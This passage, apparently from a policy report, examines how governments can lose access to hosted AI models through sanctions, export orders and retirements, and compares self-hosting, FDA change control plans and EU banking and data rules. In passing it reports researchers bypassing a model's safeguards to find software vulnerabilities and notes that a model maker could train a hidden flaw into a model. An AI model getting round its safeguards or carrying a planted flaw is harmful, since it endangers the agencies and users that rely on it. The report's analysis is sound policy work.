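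Microsoft restored the service while the sanctions were still in force, so it probably had some choice under the law. A company that risks penalties for serving a sanctioned customer, and only a complaint for cutting one off, has good reason to stop first and check the rules later. Nayara also benefited from Microsoft having an Indian subsidiary, which a Delhi court could summon. An agency whose AI provider has no local office might have nobody to sue in its own country.

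### What carries over from email to AI models

The two cases involved email and file services, not AI models. But a company that runs a model on its own servers has to obey the same orders, so the legal risk is the same.

Recovery would be quite different. Email follows common standards, so Khan could move to Proton, and Nayara could quickly switch to the Indian provider Rediff for internal messages. But Rediff could not recover the emails and files Nayara had stored with Microsoft, according to Outlook Business.

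Unlike Nayara, the benefits office would still have its files if its provider cut it off, because it keeps its claim files on its own systems, but it would need 21 weeks to get another model into service. It would also lose any prompts and agents it had saved only on the provider's servers, as Nayara temporarily lost its files.

### The US order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released one model in two forms. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to selected partners who defend software against attack. Three days later, at 5:21 p.m., the company received a US government order to end access to both for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced the same day that the company was disabling both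 models for all customers because it could not check users' nationality in real time. Its other models stayed available.

The order followed a report in which Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to find software vulnerabilities. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the order had a new legal basis. The Commerce Department treated using a model over the internet as an export, although it had advised three times between 2009 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software is not one. A bill in Congress would give the department the power to treat remote access as an export, which suggests that it may not already have had that power. An American customer with staff in Canada sued.

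Allied governments could do little about the order. Britain spent the weekend asking for an exemption, but a source close to Trump said there was "zero chance" of one, according to The Next Web, citing *The Telegraph*. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, also lost access. Allies kept access to an earlier version, Mythos Preview, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours*. Even some analysts at the US National Security Agency lost access to Mythos 5, according to two people cited in Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026).

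The department exempted some trusted partners from the limits on Mythos 5 on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 returned on July 1, after 19 days, with a new classifier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases but also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding. Blocked requests go to an older model, Opus 4.8, and users see a notice. Customers who regained access to Fable 5 therefore also had changes in its behavior to test.

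The order probably did little damage to routine government work. The models had been out for three days, so an agency that needs months to approve a model could not yet have relied on them, and older versions of Claude were still available. The episode is therefore better evidence of Washington's power to cut off access than of the harm a cutoff would do. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) calls the administration's approach volatile. That volatility is itself a problem, because a letter that takes effect the same evening and lapses within three weeks is harder to plan around than a published rule.

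### Refusals to let foreign governments test new models

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on September 1 without first giving it to Britain's AI Security Institute, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Later that month, the White House reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep their newest models from British testers until US officials had reviewed them. A senior US official defended the request by saying "they're American companies", according to a *Politico* report cited in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). The White House reversed its position in October after lobbying by Britain's AI minister, according to a *Telegraph* report cited in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026).

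The EU's cybersecurity agency got access to Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra in September after about five months of pressure and talks, The Next Web reports in *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. These disputes were about examining models, often before release, and no benefits office stopped work because of them. But they show that an ally with no agreed right to a model may have to lobby for access.

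### What a government secures by holding the weights

A second commercial provider would not help if the same government could order both providers to stop. The main alternative is an open-weight model, which a government can run on its own machines. Renting the same model from a hosting company is easier but protects the government less.

| Event | Closed model on the provider's servers | Open-weight model on a rented service | Open-weight model on the government's machines |
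|---|---|---|---|
| The maker retires the version | Service ends | The host may drop it, but another can offer it | The copy keeps running |
| Someone wants to change the filters or serving software | The provider decides | The host decides | The government decides |
| A foreign government orders the supplier to stop | Service ends | Service ends if the order binds the host | The copy keeps running |
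| Someone finds a security flaw | The provider fixes it | The host fixes its own software | Government staff must fix it |
| The maker trains a better version | The provider offers it | The host can offer it if the maker publishes it | Staff can install it if the maker publishes it |

The best evidence that a local copy protects its user comes from Claude, a closed model. The Pentagon set its own deadline to stop using Claude, and Anthropic had no way to force an earlier end by switching off the copies on the classified networks.

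Silent updates would largely disappear too. The benefits office could compute a short code from the weights file, store it, and check every night that the file still matches it. If it also saved the serving software, the prompts and the filters, it could rerun a disputed summary years later without the maker's help. The office's own staff could still break something, as Anthropic's engineers did in August 2025, but they would have a record of what they changed.

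### What a local copy does not provide

The maker of an open-weight model can stop publishing new versions or start charging for them. The government would keep its copy, but the copy would fall further behind newer models each year. Judge Katsas's remark about AI systems "trapped in amber" applies to a downloaded model at least as well as to a military one.

A government that holds the weights also takes on the security work. After the Amazon report, Anthropic trained and deployed a new classifier in under three weeks. Before launching Fable 5, it had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards. The benefits office has no such team. It would have to notice that someone had found a way around its model's safeguards, then build a fix or wait for a volunteer to publish one. The software that runs the weights also needs regular patches, and each patch could slightly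 change the model's answers.

The office would still depend on the makers of its chips. American export controls already limit which chips China can buy, so a government worried about American orders should not count on always being able to replace a broken server. It could keep spare parts, but those age too.

Holding the weights also doesn't prove that a model is safe. The maker of an open-weight model could train a hidden flaw into it, as the US government said Anthropic might do with Claude. A government could test its own copy for as long as it liked, which is an advantage, but it might still miss the flaw.

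### What self-hosting would cost the benefits office

Suppose, as before, that a server with eight AI chips costs $30 an hour and can handle the office's requests. The office needs a second server in case the first fails, and three engineers at $60 an hour to look after both.

| Part of the annual cost | Illustrative assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Servers | 2, running all year | $525,600 |
| Engineers | 3, working 2,080 hours each | $374,400 |
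| Total | | $900,000 |

Self-hosting would cost $4,500 a year for each caseworker, less whatever the office now pays its provider. Preparing a second commercial model costs $128,600 a year. A sudden loss of the main model would cost about $2.5 million, so self-hosting would pay for itself as insurance only if the office expected such a loss about once every three years. Actual accounts from a government that already runs its own model would be much better evidence than these assumptions, particularly for staff costs, which an agency is likely to underestimate.

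Sharing would be much cheaper. Ten offices of the same size might be able to share eleven servers and six engineers, at about $364,000 per office. This is a reasonable argument for a national computing service, though one fault there could stop all ten offices at once.

The office could also keep an open-weight model only as a fallback, preparing and testing it much as it would a second commercial model. If it lost its main model, it could rent two servers for about $212,000 to cover the 21 weeks it needs to find a replacement. It should choose a rental company that the same foreign order could not reach, and arrange the rental in advance because other agencies would want servers in the same week. For an office this small, this looks like the best use of open weights.

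### How much weaker the open models are

The best open-weight models are Chinese, and they trail the best closed models by some months. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the London defense think tank RUSI, cautions that the data behind this widely cited lag can be challenged. *The Economist* wrote in June 2026 that China was "probably about a year behind" in AI, as quoted in Security Affairs' *Anthropic’s Mythos AI broke into almost all NSA classified systems in hours*. That estimate compares countries, so the gap between open and closed models could be larger or smaller.

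The gap also depends on the task. RUSI finds that some open models are close to the frontier on cybersecurity benchmarks, while closed models are still better at the hardest work of exploiting flaws. When Anthropic repeated the Amazon researchers' tests on other models, Kimi K2.7, a Chinese open-weight model, found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5 and could write the same exploit code. A defender with only the open model would therefore have found these flaws, though they were simple by Anthropic's own account, and the company had an interest in showing that Fable 5 was not uniquely dangerous.

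A lag of several months may not matter for summarizing claim files, since a model is rarely still the newest by the time the office approves it. The office should test an open model against its current one on its own claims. If the open model misses no more eviction dates than the current one, a lower score on hard mathematics is irrelevant.

The case against self-hosting is much stronger for cyber defense, where a government competes with attackers who may have better tools. Senator Mark Warner said the head of the National Security Agency had told him that Mythos broke into almost all of its classified systems within hours. This account is secondhand, and the details are secret. If it is even roughly right, a government that replaced such a model with a weaker one, in case it later lost access, would leave holes in its own systems that a hostile state might find first.

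### National programs and promises of access

After the June order, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, blamed "over-reliance on certain models" and called on countries to "build out and diversify", according to Bloomberg Government's *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models* (2026). *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) describes European fears of an American "kill switch".

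Governments and companies are pursuing different kinds of independence. According to RUSI, a British group including the defense companies BAE Systems and Babcock plans a "fully sovereign frontier AI model". The European Commission has proposed more European computing capacity and open-source tools. Latin America has its own model, Latam-GPT. Singapore's national program builds on Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba.

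Singapore's approach is presumably far cheaper than training a frontier model from scratch, and nobody can take back the weights Singapore has downloaded. But Singapore relies on Alibaba for the next generation of the model. A country that trains its own model can also train the successor, provided it keeps paying for chips and researchers. If the money runs out after the first version, the country will have an aging model much like one it could have downloaded for free.

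A University of Surrey paper on the June order recommends a more modest course for mid-sized countries, which is to invest in what they can afford, especially training people, and keep spending on basic security. It also advises them to negotiate guarantees of access with other governments instead of relying on commercial contracts. Governments are the right party to negotiate with, since Anthropic could not have honored a contract with Britain once its own government had forbidden it. Microsoft has promised European customers that it would challenge an order to suspend service in court, but a lawsuit can take months, and the June order took effect at once.

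At the G7 summit in June, leaders discussed a "trusted partners" framework for allied access, according to *US export control on Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Australian think tank ASPI. Washington would almost certainly insist on an exception for national security, its grounds for the June order. An ally might do better to ask for a promise that existing government users will stay connected for 147 days after any order. That would let the benefits office finish moving to another model, and the United States could still refuse to supply the next version.

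## How medical-device and banking rules handle changes and exits

A guaranteed period of service after a cutoff order would be new for AI models, but regulators already impose similar duties on other suppliers. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets the maker of a medical device agree in advance how it will test future changes. The European Union requires banks to plan how they would leave a technology supplier, and it gives cloud customers a right to switch. Parts of these rules would work well in a government contract for an AI model, though each rule depends on something that a general-purpose model may not provide.

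### The parts of a change control plan

FDA reviews a device as it exists on one date and expects it to stay largely the same, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. A maker that wants to change the device significantly later generally has to apply again. This works better for an artificial hip than for software that its maker hopes to retrain every year. So in 2022 Congress created the predetermined change control plan, which lets FDA approve changes before they are made. Paulsen (2024), in *Approaches for managing changes for AI-enabled devices*, notes that the law covers all devices, not only those with AI.

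FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024, reissued August 2025) divides a plan into three parts. The description of modifications lists each planned change and what it should achieve. The modification protocol sets out how the maker will collect data and retrain, test and release the model, and it fixes the pass marks beforehand. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together.

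Once FDA has authorized the plan, the maker can make the changes it covers without a new application. If a change fails its tests because of something in the plan, the maker records the failure and does not release the change. The guidance isn't binding, but under the law behind it, a maker that departs from its plan is generally selling an "adulterated and misbranded" device, which FDA can seize.

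FDA also recommends comparing each new version with both the original device and the most recent version. Suppose the benefits office accepted any new model that was no more than 2 percentage points worse than the one before. Five updates could lower the pass rate from 90 to 80 percent even if each one met this rule. A comparison with the original would reveal the decline, but the office can't rerun a model that its provider has retired, so it would have to keep the first model's graded answers permanently.

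### One device and its first update

Fibresolve, made by the California company Imvaria, analyzes CT scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The FDA cleared the device's plan on November 7, 2025 (FDA, 2025). The table's last column shows an invented plan for the benefits office.

| Part of the plan | Fibresolve | The benefits office |
|---|---|---|
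| Permitted changes | A new model architecture, new training data, and extra inputs besides the scan | New weights, a changed filter or system prompt, a different default for reasoning |
| Tests | The statistical standards of the original clearance, with the new version no worse than the old | The office's own past claims, with separate pass marks for the form, the summaries and the eviction dates |
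| Expected effects | Better accuracy, against a risk of worse clinical performance | Fewer errors, against a risk of refused files and empty fields |
| What must stay the same | Its use by lung specialists as one aid to diagnosis | Its use for summaries, forms and letters, and never for deciding a claim |

Imvaria has since used the plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes a second version that also takes account of a patient's age, sex and lung capacity. The paper compares the two versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. The old version identified 34 of the 83 and the new one 37. Of the 217 patients without the disease, the old version correctly classified 188 and the new one 191.

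These gains could be due to chance, but the plan required only evidence that the new version was not worse by more than 10 percentage points. For the share of sick patients identified, the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 1.2 points worse to 9.1 points better, so the new version passed. Imvaria also kept the old version in service for patients without a lung capacity measurement, who made up 29 of the 300.

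This is a useful example of a plan in operation, but the evidence behind the update is modest. The team includes Imvaria's chief executive, and it reused the patients from the study that supported the first version's authorization. The paper dates the plan to that authorization, but FDA's record shows that Imvaria added it in November 2025. The later date is encouraging for agencies because it means a maker can add a plan to a product already in use.

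A 10-point margin would be far too loose for the benefits office. The office produces 1,000 summaries a day, so a new model could produce almost 100 more bad ones each day and still be within the margin. Tighter margins require more test claims. If the two versions are equally good but disagree on 7 percent of claims, and the office wants an 80 percent chance of passing a version that deserves to pass, it needs roughly:

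n = (1.645 + 0.84)² × 0.07 ÷ margin²

Using 1.645 means that a version worse by the full margin has at most a 5 percent chance of being accepted. Testing with a 5-point margin requires about 175 claims, while a 2-point margin requires about 1,080, which would cost $64,800 to grade. The office already expected to spend nearly that much, $60,000, on retesting, so it could afford a 2-point margin for a new model, but not for every change to a filter.

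### How widely makers use plans

Most AI devices have no predetermined change control plan (PCCP). Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that only 43 of the 794 AI devices that FDA authorized from 2023 to 2025 had one (5.4 percent). *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* gives a higher figure for 2024 alone, 28 of 168 devices (16.7 percent). If both were right, 2024 would account for 28 of the 43 plans, so the two groups of researchers probably counted differently.

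The study that reported the lower figure could not identify what discourages makers from using these plans. One likely reason is that writing a plan takes a lot of work before the maker knows which changes it will want. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation and its implications* discusses an EU proposal to introduce similar plans. It points out that the plans cover only changes a maker can anticipate when it applies, and that makers of innovative AI devices often can't anticipate the changes they will need.

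About a quarter of the existing plans had no reported method for telling users about changes. Of the rest, 70 percent relied on labels or instructions and only 30 percent on writing to users directly. A hospital can easily miss a revised manual, just as an agency can miss a new date on a provider's website, so a contract should name the person the provider must notify.

A contract should also set the pass marks, because the medical rules mostly leave them to the maker. Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, argue that American and European rules tell makers what to do without defining how much decline in performance is acceptable or what should trigger a return to the old version. They add that the FDA's incident database cannot capture a gradual loss of accuracy, because it isn't a reportable event. The EU's AI Act has a similar gap. Changes that a provider defined in advance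 don't need a new assessment, but the Act doesn't specify how detailed the definition must be, according to *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*.

### A model with no fixed use

FDA can judge a change to Fibresolve because Fibresolve does one job. Claude summarizes claim files for one customer and writes software for another, and Anthropic could hardly list every use, let alone test them all. A change might also help programmers but hurt caseworkers, and it would then be unclear whether it had passed.

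The best reply is to specify the use in the agency's contract and test the finished product for that use. FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for a device called UpDoc shows that this is possible with language models. UpDoc only manages medication for adults with type 2 diabetes, and its maker applied for a change control plan along with the clearance. McGuireWoods, a law firm, reports that FDA cleared UpDoc in December 2025 and that its maker calls it the first such device to use language models that talk to patients. The underlying models could presumably do much else, but FDA had to consider only whether UpDoc could safely carry out a clinician's treatment plan.

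The integrator would therefore be responsible for most of the benefits office's plan, or the office itself would be if it buys directly. The provider would only have to list the kinds of change it might make, explain how it tests each kind, and let the office try a changed model before the change takes effect. It would not need to know what the office's claim files contain.

The rule against releasing a failed change is harder to apply to AI providers. Imvaria can keep offering its old version for as long as it likes. A provider with thousands of customers will not hold back a new model because it failed one office's tests, and it shouldn't have to. But it could keep the old version running for that office, for a fee, until a replacement passes. Without a contract term requiring this, the office would learn from a failed test only that it was about to lose a model that worked. In the system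 that Afdideh and colleagues designed for hospitals, the most serious state is a similar one, where the new version is unfit for release and the one in use is also at risk.

Frequent small changes need a lighter rule, because nobody can grade 1,080 claims every time a provider adjusts a filter. Paulsen suggests that for devices that update automatically, the FDA would look for limits on how far the updates can go and for monitoring afterward. The office's contract could let the provider adjust filters freely as long as the model refuses no more than 1 percent of a standard set of harmless claim files, which a program could check overnight.

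Even a good plan would not have prevented the return of old instructions to Grok or the compiler bug that affected Claude, because nobody planned either change. Replacing one model with another is also hard to cover in a plan. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* warns that an FDA plan does not permit "unrestricted model replacement." By that standard, the move from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 5.5 might need its own approval. A change control plan therefore best suits deliberate updates a provider makes during a version's life, and an agency needs different terms for when that version is retired.

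### What banks must arrange before they need to leave

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, deals more directly with the end of a service. It covers banks, insurers, investment firms and other financial companies, and its strictest duties apply to services that support a "critical or important" function. The right-hand column below is again invented.

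| Duty on a financial company | Equivalent for the benefits office |
|---|---|
| Keep a register of technology suppliers, with the subcontractors behind critical services | List every model, version, cloud company and integrator, by the work each supports |
| Assess concentration risk before signing | Ask how hard the provider would be to replace, and which other contracts depend on the same provider |
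| Include certain terms in the contract, such as audit rights, notice of developments that could affect the service, and a transition period | Require 147 days of continued service after notice of retirement |
| Write an exit plan, test it and review it regularly | Run past claims through a substitute and time the switch |

Such a register would have helped the Pentagon's contractors find Claude in their products. Registers also help an official who can read every agency's entries. Ten agencies might each consider the same provider a reasonable risk, and only that official would notice that retiring one model would affect all ten in the same week.

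The transition period is probably the most valuable term for an agency to copy. DORA requires the supplier of a critical service to agree to keep providing it for an "adequate" period while the customer moves elsewhere. It does not set a number of days, so the benefits office would have to specify the 147 days it needs. DORA's period also applies only when a contract ends, so an agency would have to write its AI contract to apply the period when a version is retired too.

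Financial firms must still keep track of their dependencies on suppliers and manage the risks even when a regulator also oversees those suppliers, according to PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers*. This division of duties is sensible for government agencies too, since a provider can't know which claims would become urgent if its model disappeared.

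### The suppliers that regulators supervise directly

A single bank has little chance of making a company like Microsoft open its records, so DORA lets the EU's three financial supervisors examine the most important suppliers themselves. They published their first list of critical suppliers on November 18, 2025, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). They used the banks' registers to work out which banks depended on which suppliers. Morgan Lewis' *DORA EU regulators announce list of critical ICT third party providers* (2025) adds that the supervisors notified the companies beforehand and gave them a chance to object.

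HSF Kramer's *European Supervisory Authorities reveal first CTPPs under DORA* reports that the list names 19 companies. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is among them. National Technology News' *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector* reports that the list includes the European arms of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. All three companies sell access to frontier models. Google also develops Gemini, so one maker of frontier models is already partly under supervision, though for its cloud business rather than its models. The supervisors must update the list every year, and companies not on it can apply to join.

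If a bank uses Claude through Amazon's cloud, the supervisors can examine how Amazon handles incidents, security and subcontractors, but they have no similar power over Anthropic. The GSA clause leaves much the same gap.

Direct supervision of the listed companies is also limited. Each has a lead overseer from one of the three authorities, according to RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?*, but PayTechLaw puts the total staff at about 30, fewer than two for each company. An overseer can inspect a supplier and fine it for withholding information, but can only recommend changes. As a last resort, national authorities can make banks stop using the supplier, which would penalize a bank with no substitute more harshly than the supplier.

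The inspection power is the more attractive part for governments. After the server faults in 2025, the benefits office could not have examined Anthropic's routing logs and probably would not have understood them. A small team of engineers shared by all agencies could ask for the logs once and tell each office which days' work to recheck.

### The right to leave a cloud service

The EU's Data Act covers customers in every industry, including public bodies. A-Team Insight's *EU Data Act + DORA* explains that since September 12, 2025, providers of "data processing services" have had to remove obstacles to switching. To start a switch, a customer has to give at most two months' notice. The provider then has up to 30 days to complete the move, or up to seven months if it can show that 30 days is technically unfeasible. The customer may extend the transition once, for as long as it thinks appropriate.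 Until January 12, 2027, the provider may charge no more than the switch costs it, and after that it may not charge for switching. It can still enforce an early-termination penalty in a fixed-term contract.

It is not settled whether these rules cover hosted AI models. The law defines a data processing service as one providing on-demand network access to a shared, scalable pool of computing resources and requiring little effort from the provider. France Digitale's *Data Act What impact on European SaaS startups and scaleups* (2025) quotes European Commission guidance that the definition covers rented infrastructure, platforms and software. DLA Piper (2025) argues that the law is not limited to those categories. The guidance, the Commission's *FAQ Data Act* (2026), includes a warning that it does not represent the Commission's official position.

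A standard hosted model seems to fit the definition, so the rules probably cover it, though a court could decide otherwise. The office sends requests over the internet to chips it shares with other customers, and it can double the number of requests without contacting anyone. The definition probably still applies if the provider argues that it sells answers rather than computing resources, because the Commission's guidance includes rented software, and a company that rents payroll software also wants payslips rather than servers.

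The law firm Loyens & Loeff notes that services tailored to one customer are exempt from some of the switching rules, and that test versions and services offered for a limited time are generally exempt from all of them. A model built for a single ministry might fall under the first exception, and a preview model under the second.

Even if the Data Act applies, its right to leave a provider would not help an office that wanted to stay with Sonnet 4.5. The Act does not oblige a provider to keep a particular version running. The two months are the most notice a customer can be required to give, not a minimum that the provider owes.

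The right also covers only part of what the office would want to take with it. Taylor Wessing, another law firm, describes the exportable material as essentially the customer's own content. That should include stored files and prompts, and possibly the instructions behind any saved agents. It would not include the model's weights. If the provider had trained the model further on the office's claims, the two sides could argue at length about who owned the result.

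The Commission's experts have also written model contract terms that come closer to what an agency needs. BCLP's *Key implications for cloud service providers* reports that these voluntary terms cover service continuity and the handling of changes as well as switching. Taylor Wessing finds that contract addenda based on the switching terms usually run to 10 or 12 pages, which it considers excessive for many cloud services, though that is not long for a contract covering a model that handles every housing claim in a city.

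### Planning an exit without an equal substitute

An exit plan seems to depend on the customer having a comparable service to move to. A bank that moves its ledger to another cloud company can run the same program there and check that the totals match, but a customer that switches to another AI model has no equivalent check. On this view, a tested exit plan for a frontier model is mostly a formality, because testing can't make the second model behave the same as the first.

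A substitute model will differ from the original, but the EU's rules don't require an identical service. The Data Act requires providers of basic infrastructure to help customers achieve "functional equivalence" with another provider. For platforms and software, it requires only open interfaces and usable export formats, presumably because legislators recognized that one company's software would never behave exactly like another's. DORA also requires a bank to identify alternatives and test the move. An agency can plan for a similar move by deciding beforehand how much worse a substitute may be.

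For the benefits office, a noticeably worse model would still be much better than none. Suppose the substitute passes 86 percent of test claims where the current model passes 90 percent. At 1,000 summaries a day, the substitute would produce 40 more bad ones. If finding and fixing each takes an hour, the office would lose 40 staff hours a day. Without any model, its 200 caseworkers would lose two hours each, or 400 hours a day. This comparison depends on caseworkers catching the errors, so the exit test should measure how many they catch as well as how many the model makes.

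The objection is much stronger for work that only one or two models can do. If an agency relied on Mythos 5 to find flaws in its networks and no other model could do this nearly as well, its exit test would fail however carefully it prepared. It should still run the test before it signs the contract, while it can ask for a longer transition period or decide not to build the work around that model. If it goes ahead, the exit plan should list the networks that people would have to check by hand, and in what order.

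## Who holds leverage over whom, and what duties follow

Before signing a contract, an agency can bargain for a longer transition period because the provider still wants the sale. Once the agency has built its work around the model, the provider has much less reason to agree. Governments can also pressure providers, as the US government did in several ways in 2026.

### The cases compared

The table covers the main cases from 2025 and 2026, plus a commercial dispute in which a provider chose to cut off a customer. According to Kilo, which sells its own coding software, OpenAI announced on August 29, 2026 that it would stop supplying models to the programming tool Cursor, and proposed November 12 as the end date. SpaceX had just bought Cursor's parent company, and OpenAI did not trust Elon Musk's companies to honor its terms of service.

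| Case | What changed | Who decided | Notice | Time to replace or restore | Who bore the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude at the Pentagon, 2026 | Withdrawal | Hegseth, for his own department | 181 days, later extended | About 90% in 195 days, the rest within 220 | Pentagon staff, contractors, Anthropic |
| Claude at civilian agencies, 2026 | Withdrawal | The President | None | Not reported | Agency staff, Anthropic |
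| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 | Shutdown for all customers | The Commerce Department | None | Fable 5 returned after 19 days | Customers worldwide, Anthropic |
| OpenAI's models in Cursor, 2026 | End of supply | OpenAI | 75 days | Not reported | Cursor and its users |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 2026 | Retirement | Anthropic | 61 days | 147 days for the benefits office | Customers |
| GPT-4o, 2025 | New weights, same name | OpenAI | None | About 5 days | Users |
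| Grok, 2025 | Old instructions restored | xAI, by accident | None | 16 hours until xAI disabled the bot | Users of X, xAI |
| Claude's server faults, 2025 | Faulty routing and serving | Anthropic, by accident | None | 44 days from first fault to last fix | Users |
| Karim Khan's email, 2025 | Loss of an account | Microsoft or the court, after US sanctions | Not reported | Not reported | Khan and the court |
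| Nayara Energy, 2025 | Suspension of office software | Microsoft, after EU sanctions | None reported | At most 12 days | Nayara |

Every sudden loss of access in the table began with a government's order or sanctions. When OpenAI and Anthropic chose to end a service, they gave at least 61 days' notice. A rule against sudden withdrawal by providers would therefore have prevented few of these losses, perhaps only Nayara's, where Microsoft seems to have had some choice.

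The Pentagon had the longest notice because it set its own deadline, while its supplier, Anthropic, had very little. Hegseth gave the company three days to accept new terms, and Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic received notice of the formal finding by email on March 4, the day after he made it.

### How hold-up works

Economists use the term hold-up for a problem in long contracts. One side makes an investment that is worth little outside the relationship, such as a factory next to its only customer. The other side can then demand better terms, because the investor would lose most of the investment's value by leaving.

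Suppose an agency would have to spend $30 million to switch to a rival model that is equally good and costs the same. Its current provider could charge up to $30 million more before the agency would do better to switch. If the rival model were worth $10 million less to the agency, that limit would rise to $40 million.

Suppose the provider has spent $20 million on a classified deployment that no other customer can use, and planned to earn the money back from the agency's fees. The provider is now better off keeping the contract at any price that covers its running costs, so the agency can press for a discount of up to $20 million.

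Both can happen in the same contract, so the price could settle anywhere from $20 million below the original price to $30 million above it. If the two sides split the difference evenly, the agency pays $5 million more than the original price, because it has more to lose. But if the agency prepares a fallback that cuts its switching cost to $8 million, an even split gives it a $6 million discount. Even if the fallback is never used, it leaves the agency $11 million better off, less the cost of preparing it.

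The risk of hold-up also does damage before anyone makes a demand. A provider that expects its customer to press it for better terms may never build the classified version, and an agency that fears the same from its provider may never use a hosted model for anything important.

The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic was similar, though it was over terms rather than price. Anthropic had already invested in a security clearance and a special line of models when the Pentagon demanded new terms, and the Pentagon could not quickly replace Claude, so each side had reason to fear the other.

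A provider probably wouldn't raise the price for one benefits office, because it sells to thousands of customers from a public price list. The timing of a model change is a much greater risk to the office. The table uses the earlier illustrative figures to show the most the office should be willing to pay to keep its model, depending on how much warning it has.

| Situation | Weeks of work by hand | Cost of that work | Total, with switching costs |
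|---|---|---|---|
| No notice | 21 | $2.52 million | $3.01 million |
| 61 days' notice | About 12 | $1.44 million | $1.93 million |
| 147 days' notice | 0 | $0 | $0.49 million |
| A tested fallback, with or without notice | 0 | $0 | $0.31 million |

The last row leaves out the $178,400 that the office has already spent on testing, prompts and approval. Enough notice removes more than four fifths of the provider's leverage and costs the provider far less than a price cut of the same size. This is the best economic reason to start with notice when writing providers' duties.

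### What providers can do

A provider's refusal to sell works only if the customer has no good alternative. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, telling his staff that at least one rival, which he assumed would be xAI, would in effect tell the government, "We'll do whatever you want."

A provider can also set terms, and Tillipman, a scholar of government procurement, argues that their effect depends heavily on who interprets them. Anthropic wanted explicit bans that it would enforce. OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon refers to existing laws and policies, which the government interprets first and often alone. The agreement also bars anyone from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, so the Pentagon could argue that it had complied if it collected information about Americans as a by-product of another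 task.

Changing how a model behaves gives a company more direct control. In its first account of the agreement, OpenAI said that its models would run only in the cloud, and that it would control access and could update the filters itself. If the arrangement still works that way, OpenAI has more power over a running military model than Anthropic had when the Pentagon excluded it. Tillipman asks which term would prevail if one of those filters blocked a lawful use, and the answer isn't in the published terms.

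Timing a model's retirement is the least visible way for a provider to pressure an agency. The provider could announce the retirement two months before the benefits office's contract came up for renewal, when the office had no time to switch. None of the cases shows a provider doing this on purpose, but an agency could not easily tell whether a retirement was timed to pressure it or resulted from an ordinary shortage of chips.

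### What governments can do

Buying elsewhere is a government's most legitimate means of pressure, though the threat takes months to become credible. The GSA clause also lets agencies suspend a system at any time. Tillipman explains that under ordinary federal contracts, the government can end the deal for its own convenience or order changes to the work. A contractor that objects usually has to keep working and claim money later. Anthropic's $200 million agreement was a different type of contract, which has dispute procedures only if the parties wrote them in.

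A provider may not be able to withdraw its model during a war. Tillipman cites a *Washington Post* report that if Anthropic had told commanders to stop using Claude, the administration would have used "government powers" to keep the model until it had a replacement.

A designation affects more than the contract. Suppose the provider in the example also sells $200 million in services to companies that work for the military. If the government can frighten those companies away, the provider could lose $220 million by refusing, instead of $20 million. The appeals court's ruling makes this threat easier to use. CCIA, a trade association of technology companies, calls the ruling troubling in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) and expects it to add to contractors' uncertainty.

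The Commerce Department showed in June 2026 how much it could gain by stopping a product already on sale. According to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity. The article calls these conditions "the price of getting back online." Anthropic also promised staff and computing power for government testing, although it said some of its commitments continued earlier work. Anthropic might have made several of these commitments anyway, but its newest models earned nothing while it negotiated.

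Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* suggests the department used its power to tell a single company privately that an export needs a license. It calls the breadth of the order unprecedented and notes that nobody had explained why Anthropic alone received one. A private order gives the government more leverage than a published rule, because competitors can keep selling while the company negotiates.

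### The threat to compel supply

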